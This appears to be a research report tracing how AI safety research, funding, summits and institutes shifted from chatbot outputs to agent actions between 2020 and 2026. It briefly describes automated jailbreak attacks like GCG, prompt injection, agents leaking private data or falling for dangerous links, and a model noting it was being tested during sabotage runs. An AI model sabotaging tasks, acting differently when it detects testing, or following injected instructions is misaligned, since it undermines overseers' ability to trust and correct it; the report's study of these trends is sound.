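harm per task = chance that a dangerous situation arises × chance that the agent misbehaves in it × chance that the safeguards fail

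Suppose one task in 1,000 contains a trap, the agent falls into it 60% of the time, and safeguards stop 90% of the resulting actions. Harm would occur in 6 tasks out of 100,000. The experiments mainly estimate how often the agent falls into the trap. The other two numbers depend on what customers ask for and how a company has set up its product.

Safeguards can reduce leaks of private information without changing the model. When Cartagena and Teixeira added software that blocked forbidden calls and removed private data, the share of runs in which agents leaked private information under ordinary instructions fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The agents still attempted about as many forbidden calls as before.

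These experiments' estimates of misbehaviour may not hold in real use, where the risk could be higher or lower. BrowserART's imitation websites were simpler than real ones, and deployed agents will meet situations that no researcher thought to simulate. Models also sometimes detect that they are in a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output stated this in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs.

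## What researchers published

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at a few large, peer-reviewed yearly conferences. Safety research at these conferences grew greatly between 2020 and 2025. But most of the visible shift was towards attacking and defending chat models, while companies were already releasing agents.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence. Silva and Oduro sorted 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted for their main programmes in those years. They did this to find out whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, but their figures also show which safety topics grew.

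### How the count worked

Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing, and three cover AI ethics. Language models read each paper's title and abstract in two stages.

1. Screening: a cheap model put each paper into one of four classes, which were safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, and everything else. It had instructions to choose safety or ethics when unsure. It kept 8,374 papers, 3,172 of them as safety.
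2. Confirmation: a second model, with a much longer prompt, judged how central the concern was to each paper. It dropped papers that mentioned safety or ethics only in passing, and recorded the topics and methods of the rest. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

Silva and Oduro used a narrow definition of safety that covered work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Social bias in language models usually counted as ethics, and the robustness of a simple image classifier counted as reliability. They chose this definition because it matches the one behind companies' safety frameworks.

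To check the labels, they ran both stages again on samples of papers, using a model from a different family. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper at the screening stage, and 85% of the time on whether to confirm it. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because most papers passed and two careless judges would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

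κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.89 for screening but only 0.46 for confirmation, which implies that chance would have produced about 72% agreement. Kappa for the broad topic of a paper was 0.83, so the results on topics are fairly solid. One of the two authors judged 131 disagreements between the models and sided with the original label in 73% of them. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so the models may have made some of the same mistakes without anyone noticing.

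### What the safety papers studied

The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. It grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 160 to 580. Given the usual delay between starting a paper and publishing it, researchers probably began most of the 2024 papers after ChatGPT came out.

| Selected topic | Safety papers, 2020–2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
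| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Agent foundations | 37 | 1.7% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 11 | 0.5% |
| Control | 2 | 0.1% |
| Biological risk | 1 | Under 0.1% |

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training (training models to behave as intended) make up 72% of the total. The last four topics in the table, which relate most closely to catastrophic risk, account for 28 papers, or 1.3%. "Control" here means keeping a model from doing damage even if it is working against its users.

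Few papers covered catastrophic risk, which is surprising in a field that talks about it so much, but some of the work appeared elsewhere. Companies run their own tests of dangerous capabilities and publish the results in system cards. The safety community also developed mainly outside universities, as Silva and Oduro point out, and much of its writing never goes to a conference.

The mix of topics changed a lot as the field grew. The paper counts below follow from the published percentages.

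| Group of topics | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding models | 55.9% (19 papers) | 32.5% (about 417) |
| Attacking, testing or constraining models | 18% (6 papers) | 60% (about 770) |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% (6 papers) | 0.6% (about 8) |

Agent foundations is the theory of how idealised agents reason and pursue goals, and it is closely related to the older arguments about machines that protect themselves. Its share of safety papers fell sharply because hundreds of other people entered the field while a few theorists kept publishing at about the same rate. With only 34 safety papers in 2020, a single paper changes that year's shares by about three percentage points.

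Six papers and then eight is a tiny minority, and the work was mathematical theory that had little bearing on a model with access to someone's email. The counts might still be the steady minority we would expect if researchers had anticipated the shift to autonomous actions.

Most of the newcomers worked on other problems. Silva and Oduro link the growth in red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards to the release of chat models, and "harmful", "attacks", "outputs" and "jailbreak" are among the most common words for harm in safety abstracts. In *Security Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Singh and Gupta (2026) found a similar pattern across 410 publications on language model security. The number of publications jumped after 2023 because of work on prompt attacks and jailbreaks, while research on the security of whole systems grew only gradually.

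### Where the agent papers might be

This count is poorly suited to showing a move towards agents because none of its 19 safety topics covers harm that an agent does through its tools, though one covers the safety of several AI systems interacting. A paper on prompt injection would probably be counted under red-teaming, and a paper on a program that blocks an agent's dangerous commands under safeguards. Red-teaming, safeguards and adversarial robustness together account for 673 papers, 31% of the total, so many agent papers could be among them.

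Some appeared at these conferences. *Environment Steering* (2026), a paper on making agents safer and more useful, cites GuardAgent, an agent that guards other agents, which appeared at one of the ten conferences in 2025. It also cites AgentSpec, a tool for enforcing rules on agents, which appeared at a software engineering conference outside the count.

The count also leaves out workshops, preprints and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks. It therefore probably understates research on agent safety more than research on most topics, because much of the early work on agents was benchmarks. The count ends in 2025, and papers at that year's conferences mostly describe work from 2024 or early 2025, before researchers had built most of the agent benchmarks. It is decent evidence that most mainstream safety research wasn't yet about agents, but it can't show how large the minority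 about agents was, or what happened in 2026.

In *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used software to group 104,482 papers from 22 conferences by topic. Safety and robustness grew fastest, and work on agents also grew. But a paper on agents may be about making them more capable, so these two trends don't show that research on agent safety grew.

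A full count of agent-safety preprints through 2026 is hard to find. The closest substitute is *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), which covers 116 papers on agent security. Of these, 63 date from 2021 to 2024, 31 from 2025 and 22 from the first four months of 2026. At that pace, 2026 would finish with 66, about twice the figure for 2025. However, the list is selective, and only preprints from before 2025 needed at least 20 citations to be included.

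*Bridging AI and Software Security* (2025) dates the emergence of agent security to 2023, earlier than one might infer from the conference figures, and a more advanced phase to 2024 and 2025. A count ending in 2025 could also miss many papers, judging by growth in a neighbouring topic. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) reviewed research on how AI assistants affect people other than their users, and found 2 papers from 2023, 3 from 2024, 15 from 2025 and 38 from 2026, with the year not yet over.

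### A broader definition of safety

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, counted papers from twelve conferences, most of them the same ones. They searched 102,329 papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant results. They defined safety much more broadly, including general robustness and most work on explaining models.

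The two fields were about the same size under this definition, with 2,874 papers matching only safety keywords, 2,959 matching only ethics keywords and 609 matching both. The narrow definition gives nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers over the same six years. Silva and Oduro's model gave the same label to 81% of the papers that the earlier study had labelled ethics, but to only 27% of those it had labelled safety.

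Growth also appears slower under a broad definition. Roytburg and Miller found 510 safety and ethics papers combined in 2020 and 1,871 in 2024, a little under four times as many. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) found a 29% increase in papers on "responsible AI" at leading conferences between 2023 and 2024, whereas papers on safety in the narrow sense more than tripled. Under a broad enough definition, safety was already a big field before ChatGPT. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which includes topics such as fairness and gender bias, estimates that about 30,000 articles were published between 2017 and 2022.

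So the boom after 2023 was in one kind of safety research, on powerful general-purpose models. That definition is too broad to show whether attention moved to agents. Roytburg and Miller had a group of keywords for "Agentic Risk & Loss of Control", including "self-replication" and "shutdown problem", but they reported results for safety only as a single class.

### Was it a bandwagon?

So many people may have written about jailbreaks because the topic became a scientific bandwagon. Fujimura (1988) used the term in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, a study of how American cancer researchers took up oncogenes, which are normal genes that have turned into cancer genes. In this account, a bandwagon exists when large numbers of people, laboratories and organisations commit their resources to one approach to a problem.

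Oncogene research spread quickly because it combined a theory about which genes to study with standard techniques for manipulating DNA. By 1982 researchers could buy manuals with step-by-step instructions and order the materials by post. A young scientist who needed results for the next grant application could get them fast. Fujimura calls projects like this "doable" problems. The US National Institutes of Health spent $5.5 million on oncogene projects in 1983 and $103.2 million in 1987. By 1984 researchers were joining the field mainly because so many others had.

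Jailbreak research starts from the theory that safety training teaches a model to refuse but leaves its dangerous knowledge in place, so some input will probably bring it out. Researchers can use free models, public lists of harmful requests and programs that score the replies. They can also use GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of text that makes a model comply. The same string often works on other models. With these resources, a small university group can develop a new attack and measure its success rate without much money or any special access.

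Rando, a prominent researcher in the area, complained in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a post for the 2025 ICLR conference, that jailbreaks had become "a new ImageNet competition", a reference to a famous image-recognition contest. The typical paper changed a known attack slightly and reported a gain of perhaps 5%. Yet people testing defences still used the original GCG attack and ignored the slightly improved versions, which suggests that the improvements mattered little. Colleagues replied that even incremental papers bring people into the field and build knowledge. Rando largely agreed, but thought those people would learn more from newer problems, and mentioned agents as an emerging one.

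A doable problem in this sense can still be very hard to solve. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that researchers had made slow progress even on toy versions of such problems, and that language models have made the problems harder. Publishing one more attack is fairly easy, but building a defence that stops every attack is extremely hard. These conditions are close to ideal for a research bandwagon because researchers can keep publishing papers while the problem remains unsolved.

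Agent papers partly fit the bandwagon account. As it predicts, their number rose once better models and ready-made benchmarks had made agents easier to test. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of the area, reports that prompt-level defences are well established, while work on the risks of several agents interacting is still exploratory. Researchers seem to have started with the part of agent safety most like jailbreaking, where they could reuse their existing work.

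But the same sequence would appear if researchers were simply responding to what the better models could do. We would have to ask researchers why they changed topics to tell the two explanations apart. Fujimura asked cancer researchers why they had joined their field's bandwagon. Careers and grants were among the reasons, but many scientists were also excited that the new tools let them ask questions nobody could answer before.

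### Did safety crowd out ethics?

Silva and Oduro argue that AI safety, helped by political influence and money, has drawn attention away from harms people suffer now and towards hypothetical catastrophes. Roytburg and Miller call a version of this the "Distraction Argument". In that version, talent, funding and attention are limited, so whatever goes to speculative risks isn't available for addressing discrimination or surveillance.

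Only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Several papers found that safety measures such as toxicity filters and alignment training disadvantaged racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English, but their authors presented this as ethics research. One reason may be that safety and ethics researchers don't work together much. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations were between researchers on the same side.

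The sorting rules explain part of the gap. Papers on bias in language models were classed as ethics by default. A general reference to "harmful content" didn't count as harm to people, so a paper on stopping a chatbot from giving out bomb recipes could be recorded as mentioning no harm. Silva and Oduro acknowledge the problem with bias and add a measure that doesn't depend on the classes: of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm in the language of safety.

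Ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and stayed at roughly 5% to 7% of everything the ten conferences accepted. These figures mostly suggest that safety didn't displace ethics. Safety's larger share must have come from other parts of machine learning. The 28 papers also show that the new safety work had little to do with hypothetical catastrophes.

The critics have a point about the seven machine learning and language conferences, where ethics had fallen to 4.2% of papers by 2025, compared with 6.4% for safety. The specialist ethics conferences kept the overall share up. The number of ethics papers at the machine learning and language conferences still grew, to 836 in 2025, more than two and a half times the total at all ten conferences in 2020. Paper counts can't rule out that ethics would have grown faster without competition from safety. But another possible reason for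 the difference is that engineers often find calls for justice or inclusion hard to turn into an experiment, whereas they can quickly measure how well a jailbreak works. Roytburg and Miller call this the "Scoping Argument".

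## What funders paid for

The cancer researchers Fujimura studied chose their topics partly because grants were available for them, and AI researchers may have done the same. A funding call invites applications for money to work on stated topics, so its date and wording show what a funder wanted and when. If calls for work on agents came before the papers and before agents worked, the money probably helped create the topic, but if they came afterwards, funders were following researchers.

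### A call for harder tests

The most important early call for proposals came from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now named Coefficient Giving. Cotra (2023) announced it in *Two New Requests for Proposals* on 10 November 2023. Cotra wrote that agents could be riskier than chatbots because they would be "executing plans, rather than merely creating them". Open Philanthropy's example was identity theft, where a capable agent could carry out every step.

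Some experts expected AI agents to outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest effect on a few industries. Existing benchmarks couldn't settle the disagreement, because most tested chatbots on self-contained questions, and the few agent tests mostly used games or simple errands on the web. Open Philanthropy wanted tasks that would take a human expert a few hours or more. On such tasks, a high score should worry a sceptic and a low score should reassure someone who expected a catastrophe soon.

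Open Philanthropy was paying to find out what agents could do, including how much damage they could cause, rather than what they would do. It refused to consider tests of agents' values or of whether they resist jailbreaks or prompt injection, so AgentHarm and AgentDojo would have been ineligible. One of its examples of an ineligible project, HarmBench, appeared in February 2024, so Open Philanthropy must have added that example after the launch.

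By July 2024, when the call closed, it had funded $25 million in grants. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* records $2,937,000 for a test of agents' hacking skills. Good Ventures also lists $2,077,350 to New York University for another hacking test and $1,045,620 to Princeton for a software engineering benchmark.

### From announcement to conference

One smaller grant is easier to trace to a finished product. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Mellon University — Benchmark for Web-Based Tasks* lists $547,452 for research led by Graham Neubig on the work of software engineers, managers and accountants. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark set in a simulated software company, acknowledges a grant from Open Philanthropy, and its subtitle closely matches the wording of the call for proposals.

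| Step | Date | Time since the call |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy announces the call | November 2023 | |
| Carnegie Mellon gets the grant | March 2024 | 4 months |
| The paper appears as a preprint | December 2024 | 13 months |
| NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, publishes it | 2025 | About 2 years |

Twenty people spent about 3,000 hours making the benchmark's 175 tasks, roughly 17 hours per task. The best agent in the published results completed 30% of them. Of more interest to safety researchers, an agent that couldn't find the right person to ask on the firm's chat system gave another user that person's name. Because the benchmark measured competence, this counted as a curious mistake rather than a harmful action.

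For this grant, about two years passed between the funder's decision and conference publication, though one grant can't establish a typical delay. At the same pace, projects funded in 2025 would reach conferences in about 2027.

### Two OpenAI calls on the same day

On 14 December 2023, OpenAI opened applications for grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for research on agents, with projects lasting three to eight months (*Research into Agentic AI Systems*, 2023). The main topics were the seven practices from the white paper by Shavit and colleagues, and OpenAI particularly wanted work that could influence agents within about a year. It cited two of its own products, GPTs and the Assistants API, as signs that AI systems were becoming more agentic, so its commercial and safety interests in agents coincided.

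That day OpenAI also launched a $10 million programme with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, according to For Our Posterity's *Superalignment Fast Grants*. The programme offered $100,000 to $2 million for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, which OpenAI thought could arrive within ten years. The company worried that a superhuman model might write a million lines of complicated code that no human could reliably check. Jan Leike, who had led the 2017 gridworld study of misbehaving agents, was among the contributors.

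OpenAI didn't publish a total for the smaller grants. Matching the $10 million would have taken 100 grants at the maximum of $100,000, so near-term work on agents may well have received less money.

### Jailbreaks become a problem for agents

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas. Jailbreaks were one of eight favoured areas, but Open Philanthropy now wanted inputs that make an agent competently pursue a goal its developers had tried to prevent, rather than inputs that make a chatbot recite a bomb recipe. It was especially interested in inputs an agent might come across in ordinary use.

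The funder also favoured research on control, which means containing an AI that works against its supervisors. Silva and Oduro found only two papers on it, so the funder was asking for research that the main conferences had hardly begun to publish.

Open Philanthropy based the call partly on what agents could already do, noting that they could match experts on some open-ended tasks that take people a few hours. It preferred experiments and set a high bar for conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, the kind of work closest to Omohundro's.

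A companion call for proposals, described in *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million for harder tests of dangerous abilities and better access for outside testers.

### Chat harms still attracted money

OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (December 2025) offered up to $2 million and drew more than 1,000 entries. An equal split would have given each entry less than $2,000, so there were far more willing researchers than the grants could fund.

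In September 2026, OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* committed $5 million to research on how AI affects 13- to 17-year-olds. One review criterion was whether a proposal examined "a topic relevant to current public discourse on AI". This is unusually direct evidence that public attention can influence which research gets funded. A funder that uses this criterion will tend to follow the news, though public worry can be a sensible guide to where people are getting hurt.

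Other money in 2026 went to agents or to AI safety more generally:

- THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026) lists "agentic oversight" and severe misuse among the priorities of a fellowship announced in April.
- Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) concerns agents that belong to different owners and meet online. Testing each agent alone could miss problems that arise between them.
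- Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports more than £27 million for a programme run by the UK AI Security Institute, including $7.5 million from OpenAI. The first round supported 60 projects in eight countries.

Open Philanthropy's 2025 list of other funders includes earlier programmes from the British institute, which offered grants for "systemic" AI safety and a bounty for new evaluations and agent scaffolding. Through the bounty, a government was paying people to build better agents in order to test them.

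The table also includes two smaller programmes from 2023. *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* describes a competition for essays that might change the funder's views on AI. Work published from September 2022 onward was eligible. Coefficient Giving reports that a companion to the agent benchmarks call funded studies of language models' effects on the world. In the last column, "both" means the research could help prevent either kind of harm.

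| Date | Funder and topic | Sum | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest: AI timelines and risks | $225,000 | Neither |
| November 2023 | Open Philanthropy: abilities of agents | $25 million awarded | Action harm |
| November 2023 | Coefficient Giving: real-world effects of language models | $2 million awarded | Both |
| December 2023 | OpenAI: safe practices for agents | Up to $100,000 each | Action harm |
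| December 2023 | OpenAI and Schmidt: superhuman AI | $10 million | Both |
| Early 2025 | Open Philanthropy: technical safety | About $40 million planned | Both, mostly action harm |
| Early 2025 | Open Philanthropy: capability evaluations | Up to $5 million each | Both |
| December 2025 | OpenAI: mental health | Up to $2 million | Output harm |
| 2026 | UK Alignment Project: keeping AI controllable | Over £27 million | Both |
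| April 2026 | OpenAI fellowship: oversight of agents, misuse | No total given | Both |
| Summer 2026 | Cooperative AI Foundation and partners: interacting agents | $10 million | Action harm |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: teenagers | $5 million | Mostly output harm |

The list omits several prize competitions and the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Adding up the sums would be misleading because some are awards and others are plans or upper limits.

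### Did the money come first?

Research on agents was under way before November 2023. *AgentBench* (2023) tested 27 language models as agents that August and found that the best commercial ones showed early signs of competence. It was meant to help people develop better agents, so the topic came out of ordinary capability research as well as safety research. ARC had tested GPT-4 for autonomous replication even earlier, and Open Philanthropy pointed applicants to this kind of test as an example to follow.

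Open Philanthropy's call still came early. The announcement described agents as very new and their impact as limited, and the number of agent-safety benchmarks grew fastest in 2025. The call is therefore better evidence than the benchmark counts that safety work anticipated capable agents. But surprise at GPT-4's abilities also prompted the call, so it was partly a response to capabilities that models already had.

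The $25 million can't directly explain the growth in agent-safety benchmarks, since most of them would have been ineligible. It may have helped indirectly by paying for realistic test environments for agents and for people who knew how to build them. For example, the acknowledgments in *TheAgentCompany* include Aditya Soni, who later co-wrote *OpenAgentSafety*.

By 2026, funders seemed to be following researchers and companies. The funding call on interacting agents came after researchers had published several benchmarks on that problem and when companies were already deploying teams of agents.

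### A small community with shared funders

Ahmed, Jazwinska and colleagues argue in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) that much of the field is a single community with its own way of deciding what is true. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. Members give each other career advice on web forums, read each other's forecasts and papers, and enter the same prize competitions, and each activity strengthens the others. Donors supply the money, and members take their shared ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

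On this account, a topic can come to count as "safety" because a small group with the same funders already believes in it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) highlights concerns raised in the study about intellectual monoculture, reliance on reputation, and a small group's outsized influence on policy. Roytburg and Miller also think effective altruism has heavily influenced the field's direction.

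The details of the 2023 call give this argument some support. Percy Liang of Stanford commented on a draft of the call and later led the project that received $2,937,000. Open Philanthropy recommended tools from METR, which had started inside ARC, and disclosed that ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, was married to Cotra, who led the call. In 2025 it acknowledged that its list of research areas was biased towards those its grant evaluators knew. This shows how a few people's judgement could shape a research agenda. It isn't evidence of favouritism, because in a small field the people best able to comment on a call are often also best able to do the work.

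Funders can reply that they were acting on forecasts, which events will confirm or refute regardless of what the community believes. The boldest forecasts aren't due yet. The 2023 forecast of five to twenty years points to 2028 to 2043, and OpenAI's ten years for superintelligence run until 2033. The more modest prediction, that agents would become useful and create risks chatbots didn't, could be checked much sooner.

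Open Philanthropy also paid people to challenge its views. Its 2023 contest attracted 135 submissions, six of which shared the prize money (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). This offers some protection against groupthink, but the protection is limited when the funder chooses the winners.

An accurate forecast would make it hard to argue that agents became a safety topic only because rich donors liked the idea. It still wouldn't fully answer Ahmed and colleagues, because a community can be right about agents and overlook other harms.

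Funding benchmarks might help a forecast come true. *TheAgentCompany* suggests that models are better at programming than at office administration partly because developers have concentrated on well-known coding benchmarks. New tests of agents could likewise give developers a target. Open Philanthropy considered this danger before launching the call and decided that the benefits were greater.

### Spending outside the grants

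Public grant records cover only part of what is spent on AI safety. AI companies mostly don't disclose their safety spending, and *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) examines their priorities using published research and incentives rather than budgets. Grant records also omit content moderation work, such as OpenAI's labelling contract with Sama, because companies pay for it as part of running a product.

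The published totals also do not divide neatly by topic. "Severe misuse" can mean a chatbot explaining how to make a weapon or an agent breaking into a power company. Without the individual budgets, nobody can tell from these calls whether research on harmful outputs or harmful actions received more money.

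## Public debate, legislation and lawsuits

Only some of the public debate and legal activity shifted towards agents. Diplomats were already writing about loss of control over AI in 2023, when agents barely worked. In 2025 the British and American safety institutes shifted their focus mainly to weapons, hacking and crime. Lawsuits continued to focus on chatbots, and in October 2026 eight American states sued OpenAI over things ChatGPT had told its users.

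### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a joint statement at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. The statement, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), covers bias, privacy and deceptive content but doesn't mention agents. It singles out the most capable general-purpose models, where the signatories worried about deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control".

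Governments included loss of control in an official declaration while AutoGPT was still getting stuck. This timing is consistent with governments anticipating the risk, though the declaration was not binding and so required little commitment.

The ministers' statement in Seoul in May 2024 was more specific, describing models that might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. But the next host, France, called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and the joint statement concentrated on making AI inclusive and sustainable. Britain and the United States declined to sign it. India called its 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that AI safety for India and the Global South is closely tied to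 inclusion.

The word "safety" dropped out of the summits' titles just as companies began to sell agents. OpenAI had released Operator a month before the Paris meeting. If diplomats had been responding only to what models could do, safety should have become more prominent in 2025.

### Counting pages in the international reports

The Bletchley summit also commissioned a series of scientific reports, all chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The reports are a better record than the summits because their subject stayed roughly the same. The table compares the risk chapters of the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), with those of the February 2026 edition. The page counts are approximate because each runs from the first page of one chapter to the first page of the next.

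| Subject | May 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake content, crime, manipulation | 3 pages (14%) | 12 pages (24%) |
| Cyberattacks | 1 (5%) | 7 (14%) |
| Biological and chemical dangers | 2 (9%) | 7 (14%) |
| Unreliable products | 2 (9%) | 5 (10%) |
| Loss of control | 3 (14%) | 8 (16%) |
| Jobs | 3 (14%) | 5 (10%) |
| Human autonomy, including AI companions | None | 7 (14%) |
| Bias, global divide, market concentration, environment, privacy, copyright | 8 (36%) | None |

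Loss of control kept about the same share of the space. Hacking, weapons, fake content and a new chapter on people's dependence on AI companions filled the space previously given to bias, privacy and the other dropped subjects. The series therefore still covered harms from what models say, but it dropped some and expanded on others.

The headings don't show all of the movement towards agents. Under reliability, Bengio and colleagues explain that an agent's mistakes are riskier than a chatbot's because people have less chance to intervene before harm occurs. But they thought systems available by the end of 2025 lacked the abilities needed for a real loss of control.

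The editions in between help to date the change. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), came out in January 2025 and still covered bias, privacy and the environment, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety*. By October, an extra update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025), was explaining that the field moved too fast for a yearly report. It dealt with systems that could reason step by step and work alone for longer, and with what that meant for biological risk, cyber security and human oversight. The stated reason for the update was a change in what models could do, which is direct evidence that safety attention followed capabilities.

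*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives two reasons for updating the 2025 list. Agents had spread and become more capable, and misuse, which includes many cases of harmful output, had grown.

### Two institutes change their names

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, wanted it to study everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks, according to a February 2025 report in The Independent. By the time the government renamed it the AI Security Institute that month, its work also covered the risk of AI becoming autonomous.

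Technology secretary Peter Kyle explained the new name in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Kyle (2025) listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and announced a new team on criminal misuse. The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, which he said other government programmes were handling. Near the end, he added that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from criminals who use them.

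The government gave more attention to scam messages and abusive images, and less to bias. Scam messages and abusive images are both outputs, so it is hard to call this a move from words to actions.

People also disagreed about how much had changed. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, Fortune (2025) reported. Kyle also said the work wouldn't change. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted critics including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group. Sunak's original description makes Hogarth's account hard to accept in full.

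That June, the American government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) promised tests for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Under the statement, the center would also study foreign AI systems, including hidden backdoors, and resist burdensome foreign regulation. The statement doesn't mention agents or loss of control. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition.

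Seven months later, in January 2026, the renamed centre asked outsiders how to measure and improve the security of AI agents that act on the real world (CAISI, *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, 2026). Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new security threats, that ordinary cybersecurity practices need adapting to them, and that security worries were holding back adoption.

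The government was also concerned with adoption. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* aims to get agents "widely adopted with confidence" and to secure American dominance of the technology. The institute, which had dropped the word "safety" from its name, was now working on harm from agents' actions, partly because such harm was bad for sales. This is some of the plainest evidence that products drove attention, although the respondents evidently thought the threats were real too.

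### "From saying wrong things to doing wrong things"

Several people have said that the focus of AI safety has moved. In September 2026, the Chinese business outlet Yicai published an article by 吕 (Lü Qian, 2026), *从“说错话”到“做错事”，AI安全焦点正在转移* ("From 'saying wrong things' to 'doing wrong things', the focus of AI safety is shifting"). It covers a forum in Shanghai whose speakers thought attention was moving from harmful content to the behaviour of agents and to physical dangers.

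Shao Jing of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory reported that agents using a computer fell for dangerous links 50% to 80% of the time when they were focused on a task, and 20% to 50% of the time with safeguards added. In her team's tests on more than 300 common household hazards, models that might control robots failed about 40% of the time. These figures show that agents were unsafe, but not that people were paying more attention to them than before.

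Participants at the forum were also less united than the headline suggested. Zhang Jie, from the same laboratory, thought the remaining risk was fairly low once good defences were in place. Gao Yue of Shanghai Jiao Tong University thought it was too early for grand worries about robots, since it was still an achievement for them to walk properly and carry a glass of water without spilling it.

Western security specialists made similar claims. Sancho (2026), in *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, argued that companies must now control what a model can reach and what permissions it has, as well as what it knows. Sancho works for a security vendor, which has an interest in this conclusion, and was responding to recent break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. The argument is sound, but its timing seems to reflect the attention those break-ins received.

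*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026), a primer drafted in July 2026 with seven case studies, covers both harmful outputs and agents. It has about five pages on explicit images, disinformation and fraud using faked voices or video, and about one on agents.

### News coverage and polls

A proper test of this shift would compare the monthly number of news stories about what AI systems said with the number about what they did. Three studies of AI in the news come fairly close, but none makes this comparison.

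- *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of AI articles containing language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8% after ChatGPT's release. References to "AI risks" with no further explanation also became more common, so journalists were more worried but often vaguer.
- *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) ranked the risks reported in 27 countries. Harms to society came first, followed by legal and rights problems, effects on thinking, and unsafe content. Existential risk came fifth, ahead of environmental damage.
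- *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that the risks journalists emphasised varied with the country and, in the United States, with the outlet's politics.

All three also came out before the agent incidents of 2026. The evidence that public debate has moved from chatbots to agents is still anecdotal.

In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. The question didn't distinguish between a chatbot that gives bad advice and an agent that deletes files, so the results don't show what people were worried about.

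### Did safety move, or just get bigger?

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) offer a different account, in which the meaning of "safety" widened. "Concept creep" is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the way words about harm come to cover more over time. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. It later included milder behaviour, which Haslam calls vertical creep, and new settings such as offices and the internet, which he calls horizontal creep.

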